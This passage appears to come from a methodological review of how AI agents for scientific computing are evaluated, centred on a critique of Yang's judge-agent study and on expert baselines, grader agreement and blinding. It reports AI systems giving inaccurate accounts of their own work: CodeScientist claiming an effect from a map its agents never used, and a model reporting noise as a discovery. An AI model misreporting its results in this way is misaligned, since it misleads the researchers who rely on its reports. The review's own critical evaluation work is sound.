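A model may have seen a published analysis during training, and an agent's developers can study it in advance. Both risks are smaller when outside scientists supply their own problems and a third party holds them until the test begins. Yang used this design in the judge-agent study of March 2026. Twelve scientists from 12 institutions in nine countries each supplied six problems they had already solved, along with their answers. A coordinator with no ties to Yang's company collected all 72 problems before the system ran any of them. Yang fixed the success criteria on 15 December 2025, before the first run on 8 January 2026.

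The system solved 64 of the 72 tasks (89%) with its automatic checks and 38 (53%) without them. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper's only author, Yang, founded the company behind the system, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with each other, so the result still needs an independent test.

### The plan, judge and execute agents

The user describes a problem in ordinary language. The plan agent turns the description into a file with six parts: the region the problem covers, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantities to compute and the tolerance. For the heated rod, the file would give the rod's length, the heat equation with its diffusivity, zero temperature at both ends, the starting temperature sin(πx), the peak temperature at t = 0.1 as the quantity to compute and, say, 0.001 as the largest acceptable error.

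The judge agent checks this file and the proposed numerical method. If a check fails, the plan agent redesigns the calculation, up to three times. If the design still fails, the judge rejects the problem and explains why. Once a design passes, the execute agent runs the calculation, and the judge audits the result.

According to Yang, the judge's mathematical checks are deterministic and do not depend on the language model behind the other agents. This should help with the shared errors that Hamdi and colleagues found in agents' own tests. But the judge still relies on the plan agent's file. If that file contained half the correct diffusivity, the equation would still be a valid heat equation, and the judge would probably approve it.

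### What the judge certifies

Yang distinguishes between computing an answer and showing that it is accurate enough. A simulation has to meet four conditions before the judge can certify it:

| Condition | Requirement | A problem that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite specifiability | A finite file can state the whole problem | "Solve the wave equation", with no region or boundary conditions |
| Hadamard stability | The problem is well-posed | The heat equation backward in time |
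| Approximability | Some numerical method converges to the solution | Whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop |
| Certifiability | A program can compute a limit on the error | A column about to buckle |

The limit on the error comes from following each step's error through the rest of the calculation. If the calculation has D steps, then

total error ≤ ℓ₁ε₁ + ℓ₂ε₂ + … + ℓ_Dε_D

where ε₁ is the error that the first step introduces and ℓ₁ is the largest factor by which the later steps can magnify it. Suppose each of three steps introduces an error of 0.001, the second step can double any error it receives, and the third can triple it. The first step's error can grow sixfold and the second's threefold, so the total is at most 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.01. To meet a given tolerance, the execute agent works backward from this formula and chooses a fine enough grid for each step.

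Yang acknowledges that this is standard numerical analysis. The formula is useful only if the program can find reliable values for every ε and ℓ, which is often hard for nonlinear equations. It also bounds only how far the computed result is from the exact solution of the equations in the file, so it is verification rather than validation.

In a smaller trial, five further scientists posed problems without guidance on format, and all five results came with an error bound. Four of the scientists judged their result correct. The fifth, a chemical engineer, had asked about a reactor packed with solid particles, and the system's mass-transfer coefficients matched the expected ones only to within 20%. The system had used an empirical formula instead of computing the flow in the thin layer of fluid next to the particles, and the error bound did not account for that choice.

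Before the calculation runs, the judge makes five checks:

- The units in each equation are consistent.
- The boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem is well-posed and the method is stable.
- The plan agent has classified the problem correctly.
- The computer can afford the resolution that the tolerance requires.

Elsewhere, the paper's list has the convergence rate in place of cost. The audit after the run checks for physical faults, such as lost mass, negative concentrations or broken symmetry, and measures how well the result satisfies the equations.

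In one combustion problem, GPT-4 Turbo acted as the planner and chose explicit Euler, a simple time-stepping method. The judge rejected the plan because some reactions were about 10^10 times faster than others, which makes explicit Euler unstable unless the time steps are extremely short. GPT-4 Turbo then chose a suitable method but set its numerical tolerance too loosely, and the result was off by 18%, above the 10% limit.

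Yang also removed the checks one at a time and reran the 72 tasks. Without the well-posedness check, the system solved 50 tasks instead of 64. It solved 56 without the check of boundary and initial conditions, 60 without the units check and 62 without the classification check. Removing the cost check did not change the number solved.

It is unclear whether the public software makes all these checks. According to the company's website, Physics World Model, the four conditions are "Not runtime checks", and the system verifies them at design time and in the later audit. The checks listed for every run cover completeness, record-keeping, unaltered files and running time, and none of them tests the physics. The website may describe a different version from the one in the study, and users' runs may not get the same scrutiny.

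### Why certification fails near bifurcations

A thin column under a small load stays straight. Above a critical load, it bends to one side. The critical load is a bifurcation, a point where the number or stability of the solutions changes. A standard simplified equation for the sideways deflection x is

μx − x³ + h = 0

where μ measures how far the load is above the critical value and h is a slight sideways push. Below the critical load, μ is negative and a very small push moves the column by about h/|μ|. At μ = −0.01 the column magnifies the push 100 times, and at μ = −0.0001 it does so 10,000 times. The factors ℓ in the error formula grow in the same way. Near the critical load, the limit on the error becomes so large that it is useless.

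Above the critical load and without any push, the equation has three solutions: x = 0 and x = ±√μ. The straight column, x = 0, satisfies the equation exactly and is symmetric, so checking symmetry and residuals reveals no error. But a real column would bend. Yang attributes such failures to the fourth condition, since the problem is well behaved close to any one solution. One could equally say that the second condition fails, because the solution is no longer unique.

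Both silent failures that Yang acknowledges are of this type. One is a buckling problem, and in the other the system followed the wrong solution for a fluid flow near a critical speed. Yang proposes three remedies but has implemented none. The first is to solve the problem again with slightly different parameters and flag the result if it changes a lot. This could easily miss the buckling case, because a solver that returns a straight column at one load will probably also return one at a 5% higher load. The other two, testing whether small disturbances grow and rerunning the calculation from slightly altered conditions, seem more promising because a small push makes the column bend.

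### Results on the 72 tasks

| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an error bound and no flag from the audit | 58 | 80.6% |
| Correct, with an error bound, but flagged by the audit | 6 | 8.3% |
| Rejected as ill-posed | 3 | 4.2% |
| Rejected because the description was ambiguous | 2 | 2.8% |
| Ran out of memory (64 GB) | 2 | 2.8% |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1.4% |

The 89% success rate combines the first two rows. The rate for clean successes alone is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 89%.

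Whether 89% or 81% is the fairer success rate depends on the six flagged results. Yang reports that consultation resolved five of the flags, and counts only the sixth as a lasting false alarm. If the experts confirmed all six results unchanged, 89% is right, but the audit then raised six false alarms. If the experts had to correct something, the system did not solve those tasks on its own, and 81% is better. The judge helped either way, because clean successes fell to 39% without it.

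Yang counts the three rejections of ill-posed problems as correct, but the scientists had already solved those problems. An ill-posed problem can still have a useful answer if someone adds an assumption, such as that the solution is smooth. Reconstructing an image from CT measurements is ill-posed in this sense, and is one of the system's intended tasks. The three scientists may have made such an assumption without stating it. If so, rejecting the problems was much better than failing silently, but asking for the missing assumption would have been more useful.

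The coordinator also sorted the tasks by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Correct with the judge | Clean successes with the judge | Correct without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Standard | 30 | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| Frontier | 24 | 79% | 63% | 29% |
| All | 72 | 89% | 81% | 53% |

The judge helped most on the hardest tasks, where it added 50 percentage points, compared with 22 on textbook problems. A model has seen textbook problems many times, so it plausibly needs less help to set them up. The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a researcher who brings only frontier problems should expect a rate closer to 63–79% than to 89%.

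Some of the 26 extra successes with the judge may come from extra attempts rather than from the mathematics in the checks. The plan agent gets up to three more chances after a failed check, while nothing prompts a revision when the judge is absent. A fairer comparison would let the system revise its plan equally often without the checks.

The 53% figure is also out of date, because the models in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models would probably solve more of these tasks unaided, leaving fewer errors for the judge to catch. Yang also cites low SciCode scores as motivation, but many of those scores came from faulty tests.

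### The fall from 42% to 1.5%

The paper's abstract leads with a different result, that the rate of silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5%. This result pools the 72 outside tasks with 12 development problems and 50 adversarial inputs, so almost half of the 134 cases came from the developer. Yang designed the checks using the development problems and acknowledges that a perfect score on them was to be expected.

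The adversarial inputs were meant to make the system fail, and some have no single right answer. One reads only "Solve the wave equation", with no region, boundary conditions or initial conditions. Yang records the outcome as correct after a redesign, although the plan agent must have made up the missing conditions. Another was a request to predict which slit a photon will pass through. No simulation can predict this, and the judge rightly rejected the request.

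Yang reports 56 silent failures without the judge, 8 with only the five checks before the run, and 2 with the audit as well. The list of adversarial inputs doesn't fit these numbers. It records ten cases with small numerical errors but wrong physics, of which the audit caught seven and missed three. So at least ten wrong results got past the five checks and three got past the audit, rather than the reported eight and two.

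The 95% confidence interval for 2 failures in 134 cases runs from about 0.2% to 5.3%, and for 3 failures the upper end is about 6.4%. These intervals assume that the cases are a random sample of what users might ask, but the cases were hand-made traps. Yang suggests treating 1.5% as a lower bound on the rate of such physical errors until someone has tested a remedy for bifurcations.

The outside tasks are better evidence on their own. Without the judge, the system failed on 34 of them, and most of these failures were probably silent. With the judge, it gave one wrong answer. That answer may have come with a warning, since the outcome table records a failed quality check for it. The upper end of the interval for 1 of 72 is about 7.5%. The judge very probably reduced silent failures greatly, but the study cannot show whether the remaining rate is nearer 1% or 5%.

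### Six tasks from each scientist

Confidence intervals usually assume tasks are independent, but six tasks from one scientist tend to resemble each other. They probably come from the same field and use similar equations, and the scientist describes them in the same style. If the system has trouble with one, it is more likely to have trouble with the others.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if tasks from the same scientist are no more alike than tasks from different ones, and 1 if all of a scientist's tasks succeed or fail together. With m tasks per scientist, n tasks carry about as much information as

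n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 72 tasks are worth 72/1.5 = 48. With 0.3 they are worth about 29, and with 1 only 12. At 48, the interval for the 89% success rate widens from Yang's 80–95% to roughly 76–96%. The gap between 89% and 53% would still be about four standard errors, so clustering alone cannot explain the judge's advantage.

The actual correlation is unknown because the paper doesn't break the results down by scientist. It refers to a supplementary table about the 12 scientists, but the supplement doesn't contain that table.

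Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) handled clustering better in *Solver to System*, which tested whether models can tell valid equation solvers from invalid ones. They made several versions of each of 32 solvers, for example with misleading comments or meaningless variable names. They computed their intervals by resampling whole solvers rather than single versions, so the extra versions did not make the results look more certain than they were.

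The same problem may affect Yang's largest experiment, which compared 200 CT images with an expert's reconstructions. The dataset's official test set has 3,553 images from only 60 patients, and slices through the same chest look alike. If Yang drew the 200 images from that set, many must share a patient. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) avoids this by testing on 40 images from 40 different patients.

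### "99% of expert quality"

In the CT experiment, the system's images scored 31.7 decibels on average and the expert's 32.1. Dividing one by the other gives 98.8%, which Yang reports as 99% of expert quality. But a ratio of decibels has no clear meaning. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

where "peak" is the largest possible brightness. A difference of 0.4 decibels means that the squared error is 10^0.04 ≈ 1.10 times as large, so the system's images had about 10% more squared error than the expert's.

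The percentages can be misleading. Under the same formula, an image with "50% of expert quality" would score about 16 decibels and have 40 times the expert's squared error. The percentage also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Defining the peak as ten times higher would raise both scores by 20 decibels and the ratio to 99.2%, without changing the images.

The CT result is still good, because an extra 10% of squared error may not matter to a radiologist. In the seismic experiment, though, the differences are larger than the percentages suggest. For an underground salt dome, the system scored 23.1 decibels and the expert 25.2. Yang gives this as 92%, but the system's squared error was 62% higher than the expert's. So the median quality of 94% for the 58 clean successes doesn't mean they were 6% worse than an expert's work.

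The CT experiment used simulated measurements, although Yang calls it clinical. Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) explain in *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction* that they simulated the scanner's measurements from real patients' images. This makes the comparison more exact, because the correct image is known, but it leaves out some of the difficulties of a real scanner.

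### Setup times

Yang divides the time an expert needed to set up a problem by the time the system needed. For the outside tasks, the median ratio was 390, based on three days for the expert and 11 minutes for the system. Three days contain 4,320 minutes, and 4,320/11 ≈ 393, so the calculation counts each expert day as 24 hours. With eight-hour working days, the ratio is about 131. Another example in the paper, on the spread of COVID-19, compares 2.5 days with 15 minutes and gives a ratio of 240, which would be 80 with working days.

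These ratios would still be impressive, but other choices also favour the system. The experts estimated their own times, probably from memory, and may have included interruptions. The system's median time covers only the 58 clean successes, so it excludes time lost when the system rejects a problem or gets it wrong. It also excludes the time a careful user needs to check the answer.

A more relevant comparison is with a numerical analyst who applies the same checks by hand to AI-written code. Yang did not test this but estimates that it would take two to four hours per problem and be similarly reliable. That is 11 to 22 times as long as the system's 11 minutes, but much less than the three days the experts reported.

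### Contradictions in the paper

The paper is inconsistent about whether CT reconstruction works without the judge. One figure shows it failing, but the table that compares versions of the system marks it as correct without the judge, and another table marks it as correct for two language models working alone. The figure may show a harder case, because even with the judge its image reaches only 25.6 decibels, well below the average of 31.7 and the 30 that the company's website gives as an example tolerance for CT.

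Other numbers are also inconsistent. In one table, the system without the judge produces no error bounds for the 12 development problems, while in another it produces them for 6.8 problems on average. Some averages don't match the rows above them. The system's five seismic scores average 26.1 decibels, not 25.8, and its 15 combustion errors average 6.6%, not 6.3%. These differences are small and don't all favour the system, so they look more like carelessness than an attempt to improve the results. They still lower confidence in the figures that outsiders can't recompute from the paper.

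The most important discrepancy is that the methods section and the supplement name different language models. The methods section names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page gives its release date as 17 February 2026, 40 days after the first run. The supplement names the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, that version stopped working on the company's own platforms on 28 October 2025, more than two months before the first run, though some cloud providers may have kept it longer.

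One of the two names may be left over from an earlier draft. But if Yang changed the model after the first tasks had run, the system was not fixed when the test began, which weakens the blinding. Yang says that complete logs of the model's responses are public, and they should show whether the model changed.

### Blinding and conflict of interest

The study had task blinding, which is a strength, but Yang reports no grader blinding. The scientists compared the system's output with their own answers and apparently knew the system had produced it. Knowing this could bias judgments about quality more than checks against a fixed numerical tolerance, which leave little room for bias. No second expert checked the scientists' answers by solving the problems independently.

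It is also unclear who judged the other versions of the system. Yang ran seven reduced versions three times each on all 72 tasks, producing about 1,500 results, and the scientists are unlikely to have examined them all. The 53% probably came from an automatic comparison with the scientists' answers. If so, the two headline success rates may be based on different kinds of judgment.

Yang calls the conflict of interest significant and lists four safeguards against it: the independent coordinator, the outside scientists, three researchers who repeated the development problems, and public code and data. Yang says these reduce the conflict but do not remove it, and invites independent groups to repeat the work.

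Some of the safeguards are hard to check. The paper does not name the scientists, the coordinator or the three researchers, though Yang plans to name the scientists, with their consent, in the published version. Yang registered the study only after it was finished, so outsiders have to rely on the coordinator's word for the date of the protocol.

The three researchers' replication was limited. They ran the same code on their own computers and got nearly the same results on all 12 problems, but they started from finished specification files, so they did not test how the plan agent interprets a user's description. In Yang's own tests, the plan agent wrote wrong equations for 4 of 20 adversarial inputs, which suggests that this step is fragile. The researchers also did not repeat any of the 72 blinded tasks.

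As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the blinded test or published a detailed critique of it. *Designing Any Imaging System from Natural Language* (2026), a companion paper on a similar three-agent system, is also Yang's work alone.

The study by Berman and colleagues gives some independent support for the general idea that AI can recognise invalid simulations. For each of their 32 solvers, they made a faulty copy that still ran, for example by flipping a sign. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 93% of the programs correctly from the code alone, and running them added 1.9 percentage points. When the older Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a solver at its highest reasoning setting, 31% of its explanations missed every actual fault.

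That study used standard equations, and its faults typically made the solution blow up or oscillate, which is easier to notice than a halved diffusivity. The results make it more plausible that a judge can catch crude errors in familiar physics, but the study did not test Yang's judge or its error bounds.

Yang writes that an expert with established software will solve any single well-defined equation more accurately than the system. The system is meant for researchers who need a quick first answer in a field where they lack numerical expertise. But the interpretation step matters most for these users because they are the least likely to notice a misreading.

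### A stronger version of the design

A group with no stake in the system should repeat the study, keeping the outside tasks and the coordinator. Before the first task, that group would publicly register the protocol, the exact model and the version of the code. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task files, which would keep their contents hidden but let others check later that nobody had changed them.

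More scientists should contribute fewer tasks each. If tasks from the same scientist have a correlation of 0.1, two tasks from each of 36 scientists give about as much information as 65 independent tasks, compared with 48 in Yang's design. A second expert should also solve every task from the same description that the system gets. Where the two experts disagree, the reference answer may be wrong or the description ambiguous, and it's much better to learn this before the test.

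Each task would then go to the full system, to a version with the same number of redesigns but no judge, and to a numerical analyst who checks AI-written code by hand. Graders would receive the three results in random order and the same format. This would show whether the benefit comes from the mathematical checks or from the extra attempts, and whether automating the checks loses any accuracy. The report should give errors in physical units, expert time in working hours, and the results for each scientist.

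The test set should also include problems near bifurcations and problems with missing information, written by people outside the company. It would have to be much larger to measure a low rate of silent failure. Even if a system had no silent failures in the test, it would take about 300 independent tasks to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. If each scientist wrote six tasks, and results on the same scientist's tasks had a correlation of 0.1, the test would need 450 tasks from 75 scientists.

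## Experts as competitors and as graders

The scientists in Yang's study supplied answers they had already worked out. In other studies, experts attempt the same tasks as the AI or judge its work. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and what they see.

### Fair conditions for a human baseline

A claim that a program beats people can depend on which test items the evaluator picks. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, had 134 people and an image-recognition program sort computer-generated objects into classes. On the harder trials, the program recognised objects from familiar classes 79.6% of the time and people 71.9%. But when the object came from a class with only one earlier example, the program scored 36.7% and people 70.4%.

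Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines matching tasks, running a small pilot to check that participants understand the instructions, paying participants fairly, and reporting how much they differ. Members of the research team should not take part, because they already have ideas about how to do the task. One published claim of better-than-human image recognition was based on a single human annotator.

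Scientific coding takes hours or days and needs specialists, so its human baselines are much smaller than those for sorting images, which crowd workers can do. The table compares the AI research tasks of Jaffe and Sherburn with two other benchmarks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers biological tasks that matter for biosecurity, and in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) models build AI agents for a simulated business user.

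| Benchmark | Participants | Time limit | AI assistance | Human score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 researchers with experience directly related to their task | 120 hours, with 40 hours of GPU use | A coding agent runs the experiments, but people design and interpret them alone | Best attempt per task |
| *ABC-Bench* | Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent, and at least two years of Python | 5 hours per task | None | Average |
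| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task, none of them its author | About 4 hours | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | Both attempts |

Defining an expert as anyone with a doctorate is loose, since a molecular biologist may know little about ecology. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments, matched participants to tasks in their own subfields. Jaffe and Sherburn went further and paid each researcher for 4 to 16 hours of reading on the topic before the task. This seems fair, because a model has already been trained on much of the literature.

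Pay affects effort. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task, which is $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours and more for someone who finished sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn put their experts' salary at $119 an hour.

The meaning of a human baseline depends on whether the participants could use AI. *ABC-Bench* banned AI assistance and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-written answers, so its baseline shows what a specialist can do unaided. The *AppSci-Bench* baseline shows what a person can do with a current coding agent. This is more useful to a researcher deciding whether to delegate a task, since few would now do the work without AI, but the baseline shifts with every new model. On most tasks, the *AppSci-Bench* agent scored below the better of the two people. Its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.81 across tasks, perhaps partly because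 the people were using AI too.

Two experts per task is a very small sample. Even if both succeed, the true success rate among similar experts could be as low as 22%, because at that rate two experts would both succeed about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

The comparison also depends on whether it uses the average or the best attempt. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. Jaffe and Sherburn had about three experts per task and compared the best of them with a model's average over six runs, which favours the experts. Spending also favoured the experts, since an expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing, and a run of the best model cost $282. The model still scored higher, which is fairly strong evidence that it outperforms experts, at least on tasks like these, which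 have clear scores and quick feedback.

A human baseline can also show what experts do differently. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it risked reporting noise as a discovery.

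If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000. Many evaluators cannot afford this or cannot find the experts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has no human baseline because the right experts could not be recruited for long enough. On well-established benchmarks, its agents instead started from the strongest published method. This is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show how much a specialist would have improved the method in the same time.

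Public competitions are another way to find human participants. In the competition described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), three coding agents working without human help ranked 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams. The best human teams did much better, but such rankings depend on who chose to enter and how hard they tried.

### What published reports disclose

Readers can judge a baseline only if the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI. A report with a human baseline should describe the participants and their recruitment, give their scores, note any differences between their test and the AI's, and explain how the evaluators got the participants to perform well. A report without one should give the reason and offer another comparison. If experts grade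 the answers, the report should state how often they agreed. The paper also cites a complaint by Wei and colleagues that some reports claim scores above the human average without stating the humans' level of expertise.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met somewhere in the three reports, 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met at all. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in Google's at least partly met 5 of 19.

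Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so readers could see only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. These reports are old and concern safety tests, so they are evidence of reporting habits in 2025 but reveal little about scientific code.

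### Measuring agreement between graders

When experts grade, a second grader can show how much a verdict depends on the person giving it. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two graders who both pass most outputs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 70 of 100 outputs. They both pass 60 and both fail 20, so they agree on 80%. If they had graded independently, they would both pass an output with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

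The same 80% agreement can give very different values:

| Outputs each grader passes | Chance agreement | Kappa at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, each grader fails ten outputs, with none in common. This case becomes more relevant as agents improve, because when most programs are correct, two experts can agree on nearly all of them without agreeing on any error.

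Agreement between people is often low. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.31. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of about 0.33. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence about an AI-written paper.

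Kappa measures how consistently graders agree, so two graders can have a high kappa and both be wrong. It also depends as much on the task as on the graders. Experts will probably agree more on whether a program conserves energy than on whether a result is interesting.

### Hiding who wrote the work

Grader blinding works only if the style of the work doesn't reveal its author. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested this with one-page project plans. For each of eight research projects, a human specialist wrote one plan and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote one each. All 32 plans followed the same template and had the same formatting, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human ones.

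Four physicists and astronomers still identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had round-number timelines or lacked citations. They took specific references, insider jargon and the word "we" as signs of a human. They applied these cues inconsistently, and sometimes one reviewer attributed a feature to a human while another attributed the same feature to an AI.

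The reviewers gave human and AI plans almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. With only eight human plans, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The blinding was also only partial, because reviewers often guessed the author correctly, so a bias for or against AI could have shifted the scores. Asking graders to guess the author, as Liu and colleagues did, at least shows how well the blinding worked. Plans are also easier to write than working analyses. AI-written code probably has a recognizable style, such as uniform comments, and removing these clues would also remove something reviewers need to judge.

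*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used ordinary peer review to test The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers. Reviewers for a conference workshop knew that some submissions were AI-written but not which ones. One of the system's three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewers aren't expected to check every technical detail, and that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

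Including human work alongside AI work gives the graders' verdicts a reference point. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects, including the machine learning library scikit-learn, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and nobody told them who had written which patch. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. Without the human patches, every rejection of an AI patch would have looked like a failure of the AI.

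To correct for the maintainers' strictness, the evaluators divided the AI acceptance rates by the human acceptance rate of 68%. The corrected rates were still about 24 percentage points below the rates at which the patches passed the tests, and roughly half of the patches that had passed would not have been accepted. However, the human rate is based on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is about 54–80%. An AI acceptance rate of 34% would be corrected to 50%, but with this interval the corrected rate could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

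The maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, so their verdicts don't measure how often the code gave wrong results. Human contributors normally revise their patches in response to comments, but the AI could not. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. The blinding may also have failed in places, since a maintainer could recognise a patch already in the project.

### Reviewers who never see the code

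Blinded experts can agree that a result is sound even when the code behind it is wrong. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that proposes experiments on AI agents, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. The system made five attempts at each of 50 ideas and flagged 19 results as possible discoveries. Three outside researchers who had published in the field read the resulting papers and rated whether each was sound and new. Thirteen of the 19 won approval from at least two of the three.

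One author then read the code and logs for these results and repeated the experiments with more samples. This ruled out 7 of the 13 and left 6 that met minimum standards. Three of the seven effects disappeared with more samples. In another case, the system reported that an agent did better when it built and checked a map of its surroundings. The code built the map, but the agents never used it and chose their actions at random.

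All three outside reviewers had rated five of the seven rejected results as sound. Their soundness ratings across the 19 papers have a three-grader kappa of about 0.61, twice the value for the relevance ratings above. They agreed because they were reading the same paper, which described the experiment that the system was supposed to run, and not because they were careless. More reviewers with the same information would probably have approved the same faulty results.

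The person who read the code was not independent, but could only reject results the outsiders had approved. Each rejection made the authors' own system look worse, so the seven rejections are credible. The six remaining results are less certain. Jansen and colleagues call them "candidate discoveries" and acknowledge that they may have missed errors, since the programs averaged 506 lines and an error might occupy only one or a few lines.

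The system mostly used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rate of 6 in 19 is out of date. The gap between reviews of a paper and reviews of its code is more likely to persist, because it depends on what reviewers see rather than on which model did the work.

### Recomputing a result without seeing the code

An expert can also repeat the analysis independently and compare the results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test a system of the same name. The system explores a dataset for up to 12 hours and writes reports on what it finds. An average run executes about 42,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to read closely.

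The developers took 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists checked each one with their own analysis or a literature search, without access to the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
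| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Hiding the code kept the experts from following Kosmos's reasoning and finding it plausible. But a mismatch between their results and Kosmos's does not show which was wrong. In the repeated clinical analysis, two analysts got different numbers because they included different patients. Some of the eight unconfirmed data analyses may therefore have been defensible, and some confirmed ones may contain a mistake that the expert also made.

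The figures are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 36% to 77% for interpretations and about 74% to 92% for data analyses. The true uncertainty is larger, because all the statements came from three reports that the developers chose as representative. Still, the weakness in interpretation fits the developers' observation that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

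A typical Kosmos discovery rests on about 25 claims, so at this accuracy about five of them would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones. One run is claimed to do about six months of a scientist's work, based on the average estimate of seven academic groups that collaborated with the developers. The developers' own calculation gives 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis. Neither figure subtracts the time a user needs to find the errors.

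### When the best judge is the author

The person best able to judge a specialised result has often worked on the same question and has an interest in the answer. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this trade-off in their "shadow evaluations", the six-day study in which experts rejected both AI-written papers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper and $3,000 of model use, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not have seen the answer in training or online, and the grader had spent months on the question.

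The graders coauthored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Bias probably didn't decide the outcome here, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, although one outside AI reviewing tool did so for early drafts. The graders' preferences could easily matter more with better papers.

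A second expert with no connection to the original work is the obvious safeguard. Adding one doubles the grading time, and few such people may exist for a narrow question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) needed 45 scientists to assess reviews of only 82 papers. The second expert also needs the code and data, or the grading may repeat the shared mistake from the CodeScientist study.

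Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements, takes less work than having three people grade every output. If two graders agree on 80 of 100 outputs, the third reads only the other 20, for a total of 220 readings instead of 300. Reed and colleagues used a variant: two analysts rated most of the tests separately, then all three authors discussed the differences and voted where they could not agree. Adjudicating only disagreements misses outputs on which both graders made the same mistake.

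If experts recompute results without seeing the original answer, this removes more of the bias but takes the most work. The Kosmos developers assume that each analysis takes two hours, so checking their 55 data statements once would take 110 hours. An evaluator could save time by recomputing a random sample, plus every result that would change the main conclusion if it were wrong.

The original author can also help write a rubric before seeing any AI output and leave the grading to someone else. This uses the author's knowledge while giving them less room to favour a particular approach, although the rubric may still reflect their preferences.

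## Open research problems graded against scientists' conditions

An open research problem has no reference answer, but a scientist who knows the field can often state in advance the conditions a good answer must meet. For example, a scientist who asks where a theory breaks down can require error bars on the boundary without knowing where it lies. Lee and colleagues built *Into the Unknown*, their October 2026 benchmark, on this idea. The conditions set a minimum, so a paper that meets them all could still be unimportant or wrong.

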